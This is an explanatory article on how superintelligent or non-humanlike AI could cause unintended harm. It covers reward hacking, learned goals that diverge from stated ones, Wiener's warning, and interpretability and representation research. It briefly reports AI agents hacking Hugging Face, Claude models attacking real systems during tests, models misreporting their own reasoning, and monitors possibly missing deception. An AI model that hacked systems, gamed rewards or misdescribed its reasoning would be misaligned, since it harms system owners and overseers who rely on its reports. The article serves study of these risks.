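# Unintended consequences of superintelligent systems that do not think as humans do

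## What a superintelligence is, and the argument in outline

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, including scientific research and long-range planning. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, have long worried that such a system could do great damage without malice on anyone's part. It might represent the world, reason and make choices differently from humans, and the people who gave it a goal would then get results they neither intended nor foresaw.

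In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Good gave an early definition of a superintelligence as a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion". He also described the first such machine as the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later literature is about that condition.

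Many writers now use the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good's definition, this one allows a superintelligence to lag behind people at a few things. Neither definition requires the machine to be conscious, to think as people do or to arrive suddenly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker notion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term for AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be far beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice. Researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence, but the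 worry about unintended consequences does not depend on the speed.

No system of late 2026 is a superintelligence in this full sense. Rendall and colleagues still call it "only a theoretical possibility", though they note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems and are starting to push the boundaries of science. But OpenAI still has to build an automated AI researcher, and current methods improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to quantify. Pachocki also points out that a machine can be very useful or very dangerous without exceeding people at everything, as long as it exceeds them at enough things. Any danger could therefore arise before a system meets the full definition.

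### How developers make current systems

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which use very long lists of adjustable numbers (parameters) to turn an input into an output. Developers set these parameters in two main stages.

In pretraining, the network receives passages from an enormous body of mostly human writing and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. An algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly so that the fragment that really came next gets a higher probability. Written out, the algorithm lowers

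$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the fragment at position $t$. That is the whole task. A network that gets good at it can continue a proof, a legal contract or a quarrel between siblings, because human writing contains all of these.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The system attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This raises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)]$, where $y$ is an attempt and $R$ is the scoring rule. The score may come from human ratings, from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from comparing the behaviour with a written document that developers call a "spec" or a "constitution". Pachocki reports that another AI model usually makes this comparison.

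No engineer writes down how the finished system should think. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" because it is mostly the product of one simple optimisation step, repeated many times on a vast amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the system, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they have no full description of what it does overall, and large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them. In the 1960s, Good already expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he thought his own theory of the brain would only partly explain its behaviour.

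Developers can shape this process in only a few ways, chiefly by choosing the text and the scoring rule $R$. Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in both. Rewarding good conduct works well in the average case but is brittle, because it depends on training having covered enough situations and on the system applying the lesson to the rest. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, they respected a boundary against manipulating people but crossed others that they had learned from training in different settings. Well-chosen text can give a system good dispositions, but enough further training on very hard objectives can distort them, until the system reasons its way to whatever achieves the objective.

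### Three goals that can come apart

Suppose that a medical foundation sets a very capable system to work on curing cancer. It helps to keep three goals separate here.

The *intended goal* is what the people who build or instruct the system want from it, including what they never say. The foundation wants patients to live longer and live well. It also wants nobody to experiment on people without their consent, and it wants the hospitals to keep treating broken legs, though nobody there would think to mention this.

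The *specified goal* is what a system's designers write down or reward. It might be "cure cancer" or, if the training needs a number, a rule that gives more reward when fewer living people have a detectable tumour.

The *learned goal* is what the trained system actually steers towards. It might, for example, steer towards smaller shadows on medical scans, because smaller shadows went along with higher reward throughout its training. The term describes the outcomes that the system's behaviour tends to produce, whether or not the system has wishes.

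The foundation can fail to get what it wanted at either of two points. One is between the intended goal and the specified goal, because a count of living people with detectable tumours is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in. The count falls to zero if the system cures everyone, but also if hospitals stop looking for tumours or if nobody is left alive. Scoring well on a specified goal in a way that defeats the intended one is called reward hacking.

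Wording a goal more carefully does not ensure that a system learns that goal. Rendall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning rewards a system for what it does, while why it does so stays largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. If two goals recommend the same action in every situation that comes up in training, a system with either one earns the same reward, so the rewards alone cannot determine which goal it learns. Other features of the network and its training may favour one of them, but developers do not currently know how to tell which. The difference shows only in a new situation where the two goals recommend different actions, and by then the system may be in use.

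### Unintended, unforeseen, unwanted

A consequence is unintended if the person acting did not aim at it, unforeseen if that person did not predict it, and unwanted if that person would rather be without it. People often confuse these. When an oncologist prescribes chemotherapy, the patient's hair loss is unintended and unwanted, but the oncologist foresees it. If the foundation's system found a treatment for arthritis while searching for a cancer drug, that result would be unintended and unforeseen, but welcome.

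The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the second point, that unforeseen consequences need not be undesirable, in his 1936 paper "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He then listed five reasons why people fail to anticipate the results of their actions. The first is ignorance, since nobody can know everything that bears on an outcome. The second is error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. The third is what Merton called the imperious immediacy of interest, in which someone wants the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow. The fourth is basic values, when people feel bound to act in a certain way whatever the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which built up wealth that then eroded the self-denial. The fifth is the self-defeating prediction, where a public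 forecast changes the behaviour it was about. Marx predicted growing misery for workers, and Merton suggested that this prediction helped spur the labour organisation that slowed the process.

None of the five mentions a machine, and some of the worst cases involve no artificial mind. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons was about 600 times the Hiroshima blast. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers believed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion and that lithium-7 was inert. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they had expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused deaths, though the number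 is disputed.

In Merton's terms this was more error than ignorance, since the designers held a definite but false belief about lithium-7. They were not generally careless. In 1946 physicists had seriously investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had correctly concluded that it would not. Nielsen groups Castle Bravo with leaded petrol, DDT and the refrigerant gases called CFCs, whose inventors all meant to help. In each case, people created something powerful without understanding well enough what it would do.

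The comparison is limited because a bomb does not look for ways to exceed its expected yield. The lithium-7 reaction was unanticipated, and it did its damage once. A system that searches through possible plans for the one that scores highest might find dozens of such unanticipated effects and act on them, and it could go on acting.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw this difference early. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts by arguing that machines can produce things people did not put into them. Draughts programs of the day learned from their own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, they could beat their programmer with tactics nobody had foreseen.

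Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand anything such a machine does, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished, too late to prevent harm. He compared the human operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not realize in time that it should be used.

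In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games, under rules of victory that do not match what the country really wants, may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compares these cases to old folk tales in which magic grants a wish too literally. He expects bad results in real life too, wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose that they have communicated incompletely. He argues that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

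The last sentence is famous without its first half, which limits the warning to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to step in. Where people can watch, understand and stop the machine in time, a badly stated purpose is a nuisance that they can correct.

### The argument as premises

Set out step by step, the worry looks like this:

1. A superintelligence may think and choose in ways unlike a human's.
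2. People state goals in reliance on a background that they share with other humans, and they leave most of that background unsaid.
3. The goal as they state it, or as training instils it, therefore omits much of what they want.
4. A system far more capable than they are finds courses of action that they did not foresee.
5. Some of these courses of action do great and irreversible harm.

Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that disaster is possible. How probable it is depends on how often the unforeseen courses of action are harmful, which the premises don't specify. A system that finds a harmful course of action must also choose it over the harmless ones, and people must fail to stop it in time. Wiener's condition about interruption applies to this last step. The "therefore" in the third premise is also justified for only half of the claim that follows it. People's reliance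 on unstated background explains why a *stated* goal falls short, but not why a *learned* goal might depart from the stated one, which happens because many goals fit the same rewards.

On one view, the argument depends on its first premise. A human oncologist told to cure cancer will not consider killing the patients, because she understands what the speaker left unsaid. Omissions cause trouble only when the listener does not fill them in as the speaker would, which is the situation Wiener describes as two agencies foreign to each other.

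On the other view, unintended consequences do not depend on a system thinking differently from humans. The designers of Castle Bravo were human, and they underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of two and a half. Wiener also uses a human example to show that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. A clever Greek slave ends up dominating his duller Roman master, though he presumably understood his master's wishes very well. Rendall and colleagues raise the corresponding possibility that a machine might recognise what its designers really want and still pursue the objective they gave it.

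Whether that last case counts against the first premise depends on what "think and choose" means. A system that understood people perfectly but was not moved by what they want would think much as a human does and choose quite differently. The distinction matters in practice because, if unlikeness is the source of the danger, making machine minds more like human ones should reduce it, but if the source is great capability with the wrong aim, a thoroughly human-like superintelligence could be just as dangerous. Pachocki titles his essay after an alien mind, but his claim is more cautious than the first premise might suggest, and one can accept it without deciding how alien the mind is. He argues that because machine intelligence comes from a different process, people *cannot assume* that it holds to human principles or extends them to new cases as a human would.

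## Ways in which a mind can differ from a human one

The phrase "does not think as humans do" covers several properties, and a mind could have some of them without the others. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that an artificial intellect need not have humanlike motives and, separately, that it may not have a humanlike psyche. He included in the psyche the way it thinks, the errors it tends to make and its inner conscious life, "if it has one". One machine might therefore reason much as a human engineer does while caring only about paperclips, and another might be devoted to human welfare but reason in ways that no person could follow. The phrase describes both machines, though they would call for quite different precautions.

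### Seven properties

A mind's *profile of abilities* is the pattern of tasks that it does well and badly. In people, abilities tend to occur together. A chess grandmaster can also explain the rules, find the playing hall and notice that an opponent looks ill. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only choose moves. Pachocki holds that the intelligence of today's large neural networks is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He adds that as a system surpasses people in more abilities, they find it harder to work out how capable it is. People who underestimate a system will also underestimate the range of things it might do to pursue the goal they give it.

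*Speed, memory and copying* depend on what a mind runs on. Bostrom points out that once someone has built an artificial mind, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. The same would be true of an "upload", a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain that preserves the person's memories and personality. Someone could copy an uploaded accountant ten thousand times within a week, and every copy would keep her habits, loyalties and blind spots. Each would think just as a human does, but a misjudgement that used to affect one office would now affect ten thousand.

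A mind's *concepts* are the distinctions it uses to sort the world. People differ from each other in their concepts too. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that Russian speakers must choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue, while English speakers can just say "blue". (English speakers can still see the difference, so the lack of a word does not prove the lack of a concept.) The paper also gives a more remote example, the electronic nose, an array of gas sensors. A network that learns from its readings may group smells by how the whole array responds over time, which is not a natural category for people.

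*Generalisation* is how a mind extends a lesson to situations the lesson did not cover. A child who learns not to hit her brother usually grasps that she should not hit the neighbour's boy either. A different learner might think the lesson applies only to brothers. Both would behave well towards a brother, so the difference would show only when they met another child.

Minds also differ in their *kinds of mistake*. Bostrom expected that an artificial intellect might easily avoid some human errors and biases but be prone to others "that not even the most hapless human would make". For example, a satnav can store every turning on a route and still direct a driver down a boat ramp into a lake. Institutions mostly guard against human mistakes. They require second signatures because people steal and rest breaks because people get tired, but neither rule helps much against an error nobody would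 think to look for.

A mind's *motives* are whatever leads it to choose one action over another. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but Bostrom sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence that has serving humanity as its top goal and no wish to free itself. He thinks one could equally want only to make as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change that goal. He later generalised this into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Minds can also differ in how their motives fit together. Humans have competing drives that shift with their state, and Bostrom suspects we may have no single top goal. He recommended giving a superintelligence one explicit top goal, because it would then have no reason to replace that goal. Developers who train neural networks have no direct way to follow this advice.

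Finally, a mind's *inner life* is whatever it consciously experiences, if it experiences anything. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk on the website Edge, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) suggests that consciousness has several aspects that occur together in humans but could occur separately in a machine. He tends to think a system could have human-level intelligence without being conscious.

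The chess computer Deep Blue shows how a system can match a human in one respect and differ in most others. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how it worked. Deep Blue examined an enormous number of future positions every second and rated each with a fairly crude formula. Garry Kasparov looked at far fewer and relied on a trained sense of which were promising. Deep Blue's engineers understood all of its code, so people can be sure that it had no love of chess and no desire to be the best. A promising young player who lost those feelings would probably stop improving. Yet Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level and made some moves he would have been proud of. Thinking differently from a human does not by itself lead to behaving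 differently, so the premise that a superintelligence may think and choose unlike a human is of little use until someone specifies the differences.

### What follows from a different origin

For Pachocki, the main difference is in how a mind generalises. If a colleague has been honest with you about money, deadlines and her own mistakes, you expect her to be honest about something new, such as a lost document, and you are usually right. You can extrapolate like this because you and she have similar brains and upbringings, and so group situations in similar ways. Pachocki is cautious about machines because their origin is different, which removes this reason for extrapolating. Good behaviour in a hundred tested situations is still evidence about the next one, but nobody knows how strong it is.

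This argument concerns what people may assume, and it does not establish that machines generalise differently from humans. Different processes can produce similar results, as the wings of birds, bats and aircraft show. Researchers therefore have to investigate whether training has produced something like human generalisation. Pachocki says that they have no satisfactory theory of generalisation to guide them and are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He also expects the problem to grow, because smarter systems work with more abstract concepts and in settings less like those in their training.

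He distinguishes two things developers want. *Goal alignment* means that a system tries to accomplish the goal someone gives it. *Value alignment* means that it follows high-level principles and extends them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar. The argument from origin is most worrying for value alignment, because in an unfamiliar situation there may be no instruction that settles what to do.

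In Pachocki's example, the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke into computers but did not manipulate people. They generalised unevenly, but that isn't obviously inhuman, since many burglars would never swindle a neighbour. The case is better evidence for Pachocki's caution about extrapolating from good behaviour than for the idea that the agents were alien.

### Distinctions for which humans have no concept

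People mean several things when they call an AI alien, and Pierucci and colleagues try to separate them. One kind of alienness concerns capability, since a system might do familiar things far better than people can or have an odd mixture of strengths. They put Pachocki's essay under capability, although his main point about generalisation seems to belong at least as much with their next kind, which concerns goals and dispositions. A network might have learned to play a humanlike assistant whom ordinary psychological words describe well, or there might be an agent underneath that only acts the part and has strange goals of its own. A system might also have alien ideas, such as research proposals that scientists were unlikely to think of but could understand once they read them.

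In all of these cases, people could still describe the difference. Pierucci and colleagues propose a stronger kind of difference, in which a system uses *xeno-representations*. A representation is an internal pattern that encodes a distinction for use in computation, and a xeno-representation encodes a distinction for which humans have no adequate concept. They imagine a pattern that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that seems about to resolve but doesn't, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Expectation violation" roughly describes all four, but the pattern might encode something more precise that humans have never had reason to notice.

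If such representations guided a system's choices, unintended consequences would be harder to prevent. People write goals and prohibitions in human concepts, so their rules might not exclude an action that depends on a distinction those concepts do not capture. A monitor built to detect deception or power-seeking might also miss such an action.

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with a counting argument. They define a property as any set of the internal states that a network can be in at some point in its computation, which distinguishes the states in the set from the rest. Three states allow $2^3 = 8$ properties, and $N$ states allow $2^N$. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code. If there are infinitely many states, as in the usual mathematical idealisation, Cantor's theorem implies that there are more properties than finite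 descriptions, so some properties have no description.

Real networks have finitely many states, so someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. But the description can be too long for anyone to read. For example, a network of 100 units, each either on or off, has $N = 2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, and therefore $2^N$ properties. There are fewer than $2^k$ strings shorter than $k$ binary digits, so nearly all of these properties need a description about $10^{30}$ digits long.

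The mathematics is right, but it shows very little about trained models. Almost every property in the count is an arbitrary set of states that plays no part in what the network does. Pierucci and colleagues accept this, and say that whether trained networks use any distinctions beyond human concepts is an empirical question. The same count applies to a human brain or a jar of gas, so it cannot show that a language model's distinctions are stranger than a person's. It also counts descriptions, while the claim is about concepts. If researchers found a xeno-representation, they would record its coordinates or a procedure for detecting it. Either record is a finite description, so anything they could find this way would be describable.

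The argument about where researchers look seems more useful to me than the counting, in the sense that it could change what people do next.

Most methods for studying neural networks start with a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and search the network for a matching pattern. These methods will mostly find human concepts, whatever else the network contains. The findings so far look familiar, but this is only weak evidence that networks contain nothing unfamiliar. It is also no evidence that they contain anything unfamiliar.

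Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for patterns that researchers can locate reliably, that change the model's behaviour when someone alters them, and that nobody can give a stable human label, however often they try. The last condition is hard to establish, because researchers may fail to find a label only because they lack the right concept. Students now learn about entropy in a term, for example, but nobody had the concept in 1800. Xeno-representations are a coherent possibility that nobody has confirmed, and the paper's own catalogue of them is hypothetical. Pierucci and colleagues also warn against reading one into the 2026 incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real computer systems during security tests.

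### The space of possible minds

An older argument for expecting AI to be unlike us starts from the variety of minds that could exist. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman named the idea in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Shanahan describes this space as including every biological mind on Earth, minds that could have evolved but never did, extraterrestrials, and every AI that people might build. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many. But a programmer can create endless versions of any program by adding idle instructions that don't change how it thinks, so an infinite number of minds doesn't by itself establish the variety that the argument also needs.

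Yudkowsky drew the best-known conclusion from it in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Possible minds are enormously numerous and varied.
2. Human minds all sit close together among them, because humans belong to one sexually reproducing species and share a brain architecture.
3. The term "AI" does not pick out a similar cluster. It covers a vast range of designs, and two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.
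4. So nobody should expect an AI to be like a human, or like other AIs, merely because it is a mind.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should avoid generalising about all minds. If we count only minds whose makeup fits in a trillion bits, there are up to about $2^{10^{12}}$ of them. A claim that every mind does something, or that none does, has that many chances to be false.

One of Yudkowsky's supporting points is weaker. He notes that humans and petunias share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. A commenter, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but replied that a shared part is little evidence of how similar two wholes are. Every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play.

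Readers can easily slide from Yudkowsky's moral to a stronger conclusion, that an AI will *probably* be alien because humans occupy such a tiny part of the space. This doesn't follow. In a discussion thread that MinibearRex opened in 2012 for rereading the post, one commenter objected that the odds of somebody creating a particular kind of mind have almost nothing to do with its share of the space. Developers do not draw minds at random. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible minds and $S$ the part of it that is humanlike, then the relevant probability is

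$$P(\text{humanlike}) = \sum_{m \in S} P(m \mid \text{how developers build it}),$$

and the ratio $|S|/|\Omega|$ does not appear in it. Almost every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but nobody who takes a novel off a shelf expects gibberish.

The important question is therefore which minds training tends to produce. Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of requirements, which he called niches, and argued that many different architectures can succeed, each in its own way. Training also imposes requirements, which rule out most of $\Omega$ but may still leave many different minds that meet them equally well.

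Someone who expects AI to be alien can reply that training and evolution impose very different requirements. Natural selection worked through bodies that had to find food, attract mates and live among relatives and rivals. Vengefulness and a sense of fairness depend on brain circuits that evolved under those pressures. A network could predict text well and earn high scores without those circuits. Someone making this reply can accept the objection's point that training does not sample minds at random, but argue that this is no reason to think training favours human-like minds.

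Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap between a language model's concepts and ours because people wrote most of what it learned from. This argument is stronger for some of the seven properties than for others. A network needs some concept of anger to predict how an angry letter will continue, but it does not need to be angry. Training on human text is therefore a good reason to expect human concepts, a weaker reason to expect human motives, and no reason to expect human speed or a mind that nobody can copy.

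### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

People who lack evidence about an unfamiliar mind tend to assume it fits one of two stereotypes. *Anthropomorphism* is assuming without evidence that a system thinks or wants as a human does. *Mechanomorphism* is assuming without evidence that an AI behaves like a stereotypical machine, cold and literal.

The essay on *If Anyone Builds It* gives examples of two errors, anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism. Predicting that AIs will resent their years of unpaid work and take revenge is anthropomorphic, because it presumes human emotions. It is mechanomorphic to predict that an AI will blindly continue its task until it destroys humanity, never knowing that people wanted something else. A system good enough at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, and the concern in the essay is that it would not care. *The Matrix* makes both errors,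 because its supposedly cold and logical machines feel an emotion, disgust, toward human emotion.

Kasparov's forecasts show how mechanomorphism can mislead an expert. In 1989 he said it was ridiculous to think a computer could become world champion, because a machine would always remain a machine. In 1996 an early version of Deep Blue offered him a pawn for a long-term advantage, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He still won that match, and concluded that the computer drifted when it had no concrete target to calculate towards and that he had a few years left. He lost the rematch in 1997. He seems to have expected a machine to play like a person who never had inspired moves. But inspired moves tend to win, so a program can find some of them just by searching for winning moves.

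Each stereotype also suggests an inadequate precaution against unintended consequences. Someone who expects a literal-minded machine will concentrate on closing loopholes in the wording of its goal, which may not help if the system understands the wording and pursues something else. Those who expect the system to think like a person will rely on its common decency to cover whatever the wording leaves out.

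Both errors are faults of reasoning, whatever the conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI is likely to be lethal, but they reject the story about revenge because it assumes without argument that an AI would be vengeful. Likewise, attributing a human trait to a machine is not anthropomorphism if there is evidence for the trait. Someone who predicts that a chatbot will apologise when corrected is usually right, and can point to many earlier apologies.

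## How far today's AI systems think as humans do

Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence about how humanlike today's AI systems are. They can observe what a system does, record the numbers inside it while it works, and change some of those numbers to see how the output changes. The results are mixed, partly because they concern different properties. For example, a network can have a human concept but use it in a way no human would.

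### How a language model adds two numbers

Arithmetic is a good first case because most people remember learning it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, therefore trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million simpler units, called features. Each feature is active only occasionally, and someone who reads the passages that activate it can often say what it stands for. The researchers could then follow which features influenced which others as the model reached an answer.

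Haiku adds along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Haiku's answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But in that same conversation, it had produced the 95 using its features for estimating and for last digits. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two differ because a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do the arithmetic directly.

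The method is only moderately strange. People also memorise single-digit sums, and many estimate before they settle the last digit. People also often give tidy explanations of things they did without noticing how. The study gives firmer support to a narrower point: a model's account of its own reasoning can sound exactly like a person's and still be wrong, so asking a system why it chose a plan is not a reliable way to find out.

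Haiku had learned the last-digit feature as a general tool for addition and used it even when the text only implied a sum. In one citation, the journal's numbering counted from 1959 and the volume was 36, so the year had to be 1995. The same feature was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge limits to these findings. Their second network imitates Haiku imperfectly, and the activity it fails to reproduce goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample.

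### Human concepts, and how researchers find them

In other cases, researchers using the same method found steps that a person might well take. Haiku correctly completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, a list of symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word did not appear in the prompt. Those features led Haiku to suggest asking about disturbed vision, as a doctor might. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits another possible diagnosis.

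Haiku's concepts are also partly independent of any one language. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question.

It would be surprising if training on human writing produced nothing of this kind. In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that because pretraining comes first, a model has to understand what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness very early in its development. He concludes that those concepts are already available when later training starts to shape what the system steers towards.

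Carlsmith contrasts AI training with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often use as a comparison. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but it could not have made humans want to spread their genes, because until recently no human had the concept of a gene. Humans ended up wanting food, sex and company instead. A developer who rewards honest answers, however, is training a network that already distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. Carlsmith thinks this makes the human concept of honesty more likely to shape the system's motives.

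Carlsmith's claim is only about likelihood. He accepts that a system can know what a word means without being motivated by it. The reward may also favour a similar concept that the network learned just as early, such as "sounds honest to the person giving the rating". Learning the right concept early makes it available for training to reinforce, along with thousands of others.

The selection effect from the previous section also applies to evidence from inside networks, since a search that starts from human concepts mostly finds human concepts. A probe, one of the techniques that Pierucci and colleagues survey, is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's internal activity. Researchers can train one only on examples that somebody has already labelled. Other methods compare the network's activity on two sets of inputs that a person has to sort first, such as truthful and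 untruthful sentences.

Suppose that $H$ is the hypothesis that a network's concepts are mostly human, $A$ the hypothesis that they are mostly not, and $E$ the discovery of a pattern for truthfulness. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid A)} \cdot \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}.$$

A network whose concepts were mostly unfamiliar could still have a concept of truthfulness, since it would need one to predict human text. The first ratio on the right is therefore close to 1, and finding this concept should hardly change anyone's opinion of the network as a whole.

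The features in Haiku are a better test, because the second network found them without using labels. People introduce selection later, when they decide what each feature stands for and which traces make enough sense to publish. The swapping experiments avoid part of this problem. Changing Texas to California changed the answer, so the human concept contributed to the answer in that case. But the experiments do not measure what proportion of the whole computation such concepts account for.

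### The J-space

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a technique called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The technique finds the patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely to appear later in a model's output. They call this set of patterns the J-space, and it contains what the model is ready to output at a given moment, whether or not it does.

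They compare it to the global workspace proposed by a theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain does most of its processing without our awareness, but a small part becomes available to many other processes at once, so a person can report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and place the J-space in a band of the network's intermediate layers.

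According to Anthropic, the J-space does some of what a workspace should do. Once a pattern for France is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Claude does most things without the J-space, including speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts. When researchers prevented Claude from using it, Claude still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

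This is a similarity in organisation that nobody deliberately built in. It is useful for predicting what a system will do, because if difficult reasoning has to pass through patterns tied to words, people may be able to read some of it before the system acts. But the tool selects for words by design, so it cannot show how humanlike the rest of the network is, and most of the processing happens there. The result also does not show whether Claude has experiences, a conclusion shared by Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article that reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

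### Whether different networks converge

AI systems might get human-like concepts from the world itself as well as from human writing, because the world may have a structure that any capable learner ends up representing. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. If that is right and human brains converge on the same model, a superintelligence might share most of our categories regardless of how its developers trained it.

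Researchers can test this using pictures with captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a space, and a language model does the same for each caption. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall layout of the two spaces. A local measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each picture-caption pair in each space and counts how many appear in both.

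Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more similar for reasons that have nothing to do with shared content. One reason is width, the number of dimensions $d$ in each space. Suppose that two sets of representations are completely independent, with a variance of 1 in every dimension and no correlation between dimensions. Over $n$ items, the expected squared size of the matrix of covariances between them is

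$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

which is above zero and increases with width. CKA depends on this quantity, so its chance level rises roughly as $d/n$. For the local measure with $k$ neighbours, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$, however wide the networks are. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 1%.

The other reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. The more pairs they try, the higher the best score is likely to be by chance. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both effects tend to raise their scores.

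To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, and then recompute the score, including the search for the best layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold $\tau$ that chance alone rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A match no better than chance gets 0, and a perfect match still gets 1.

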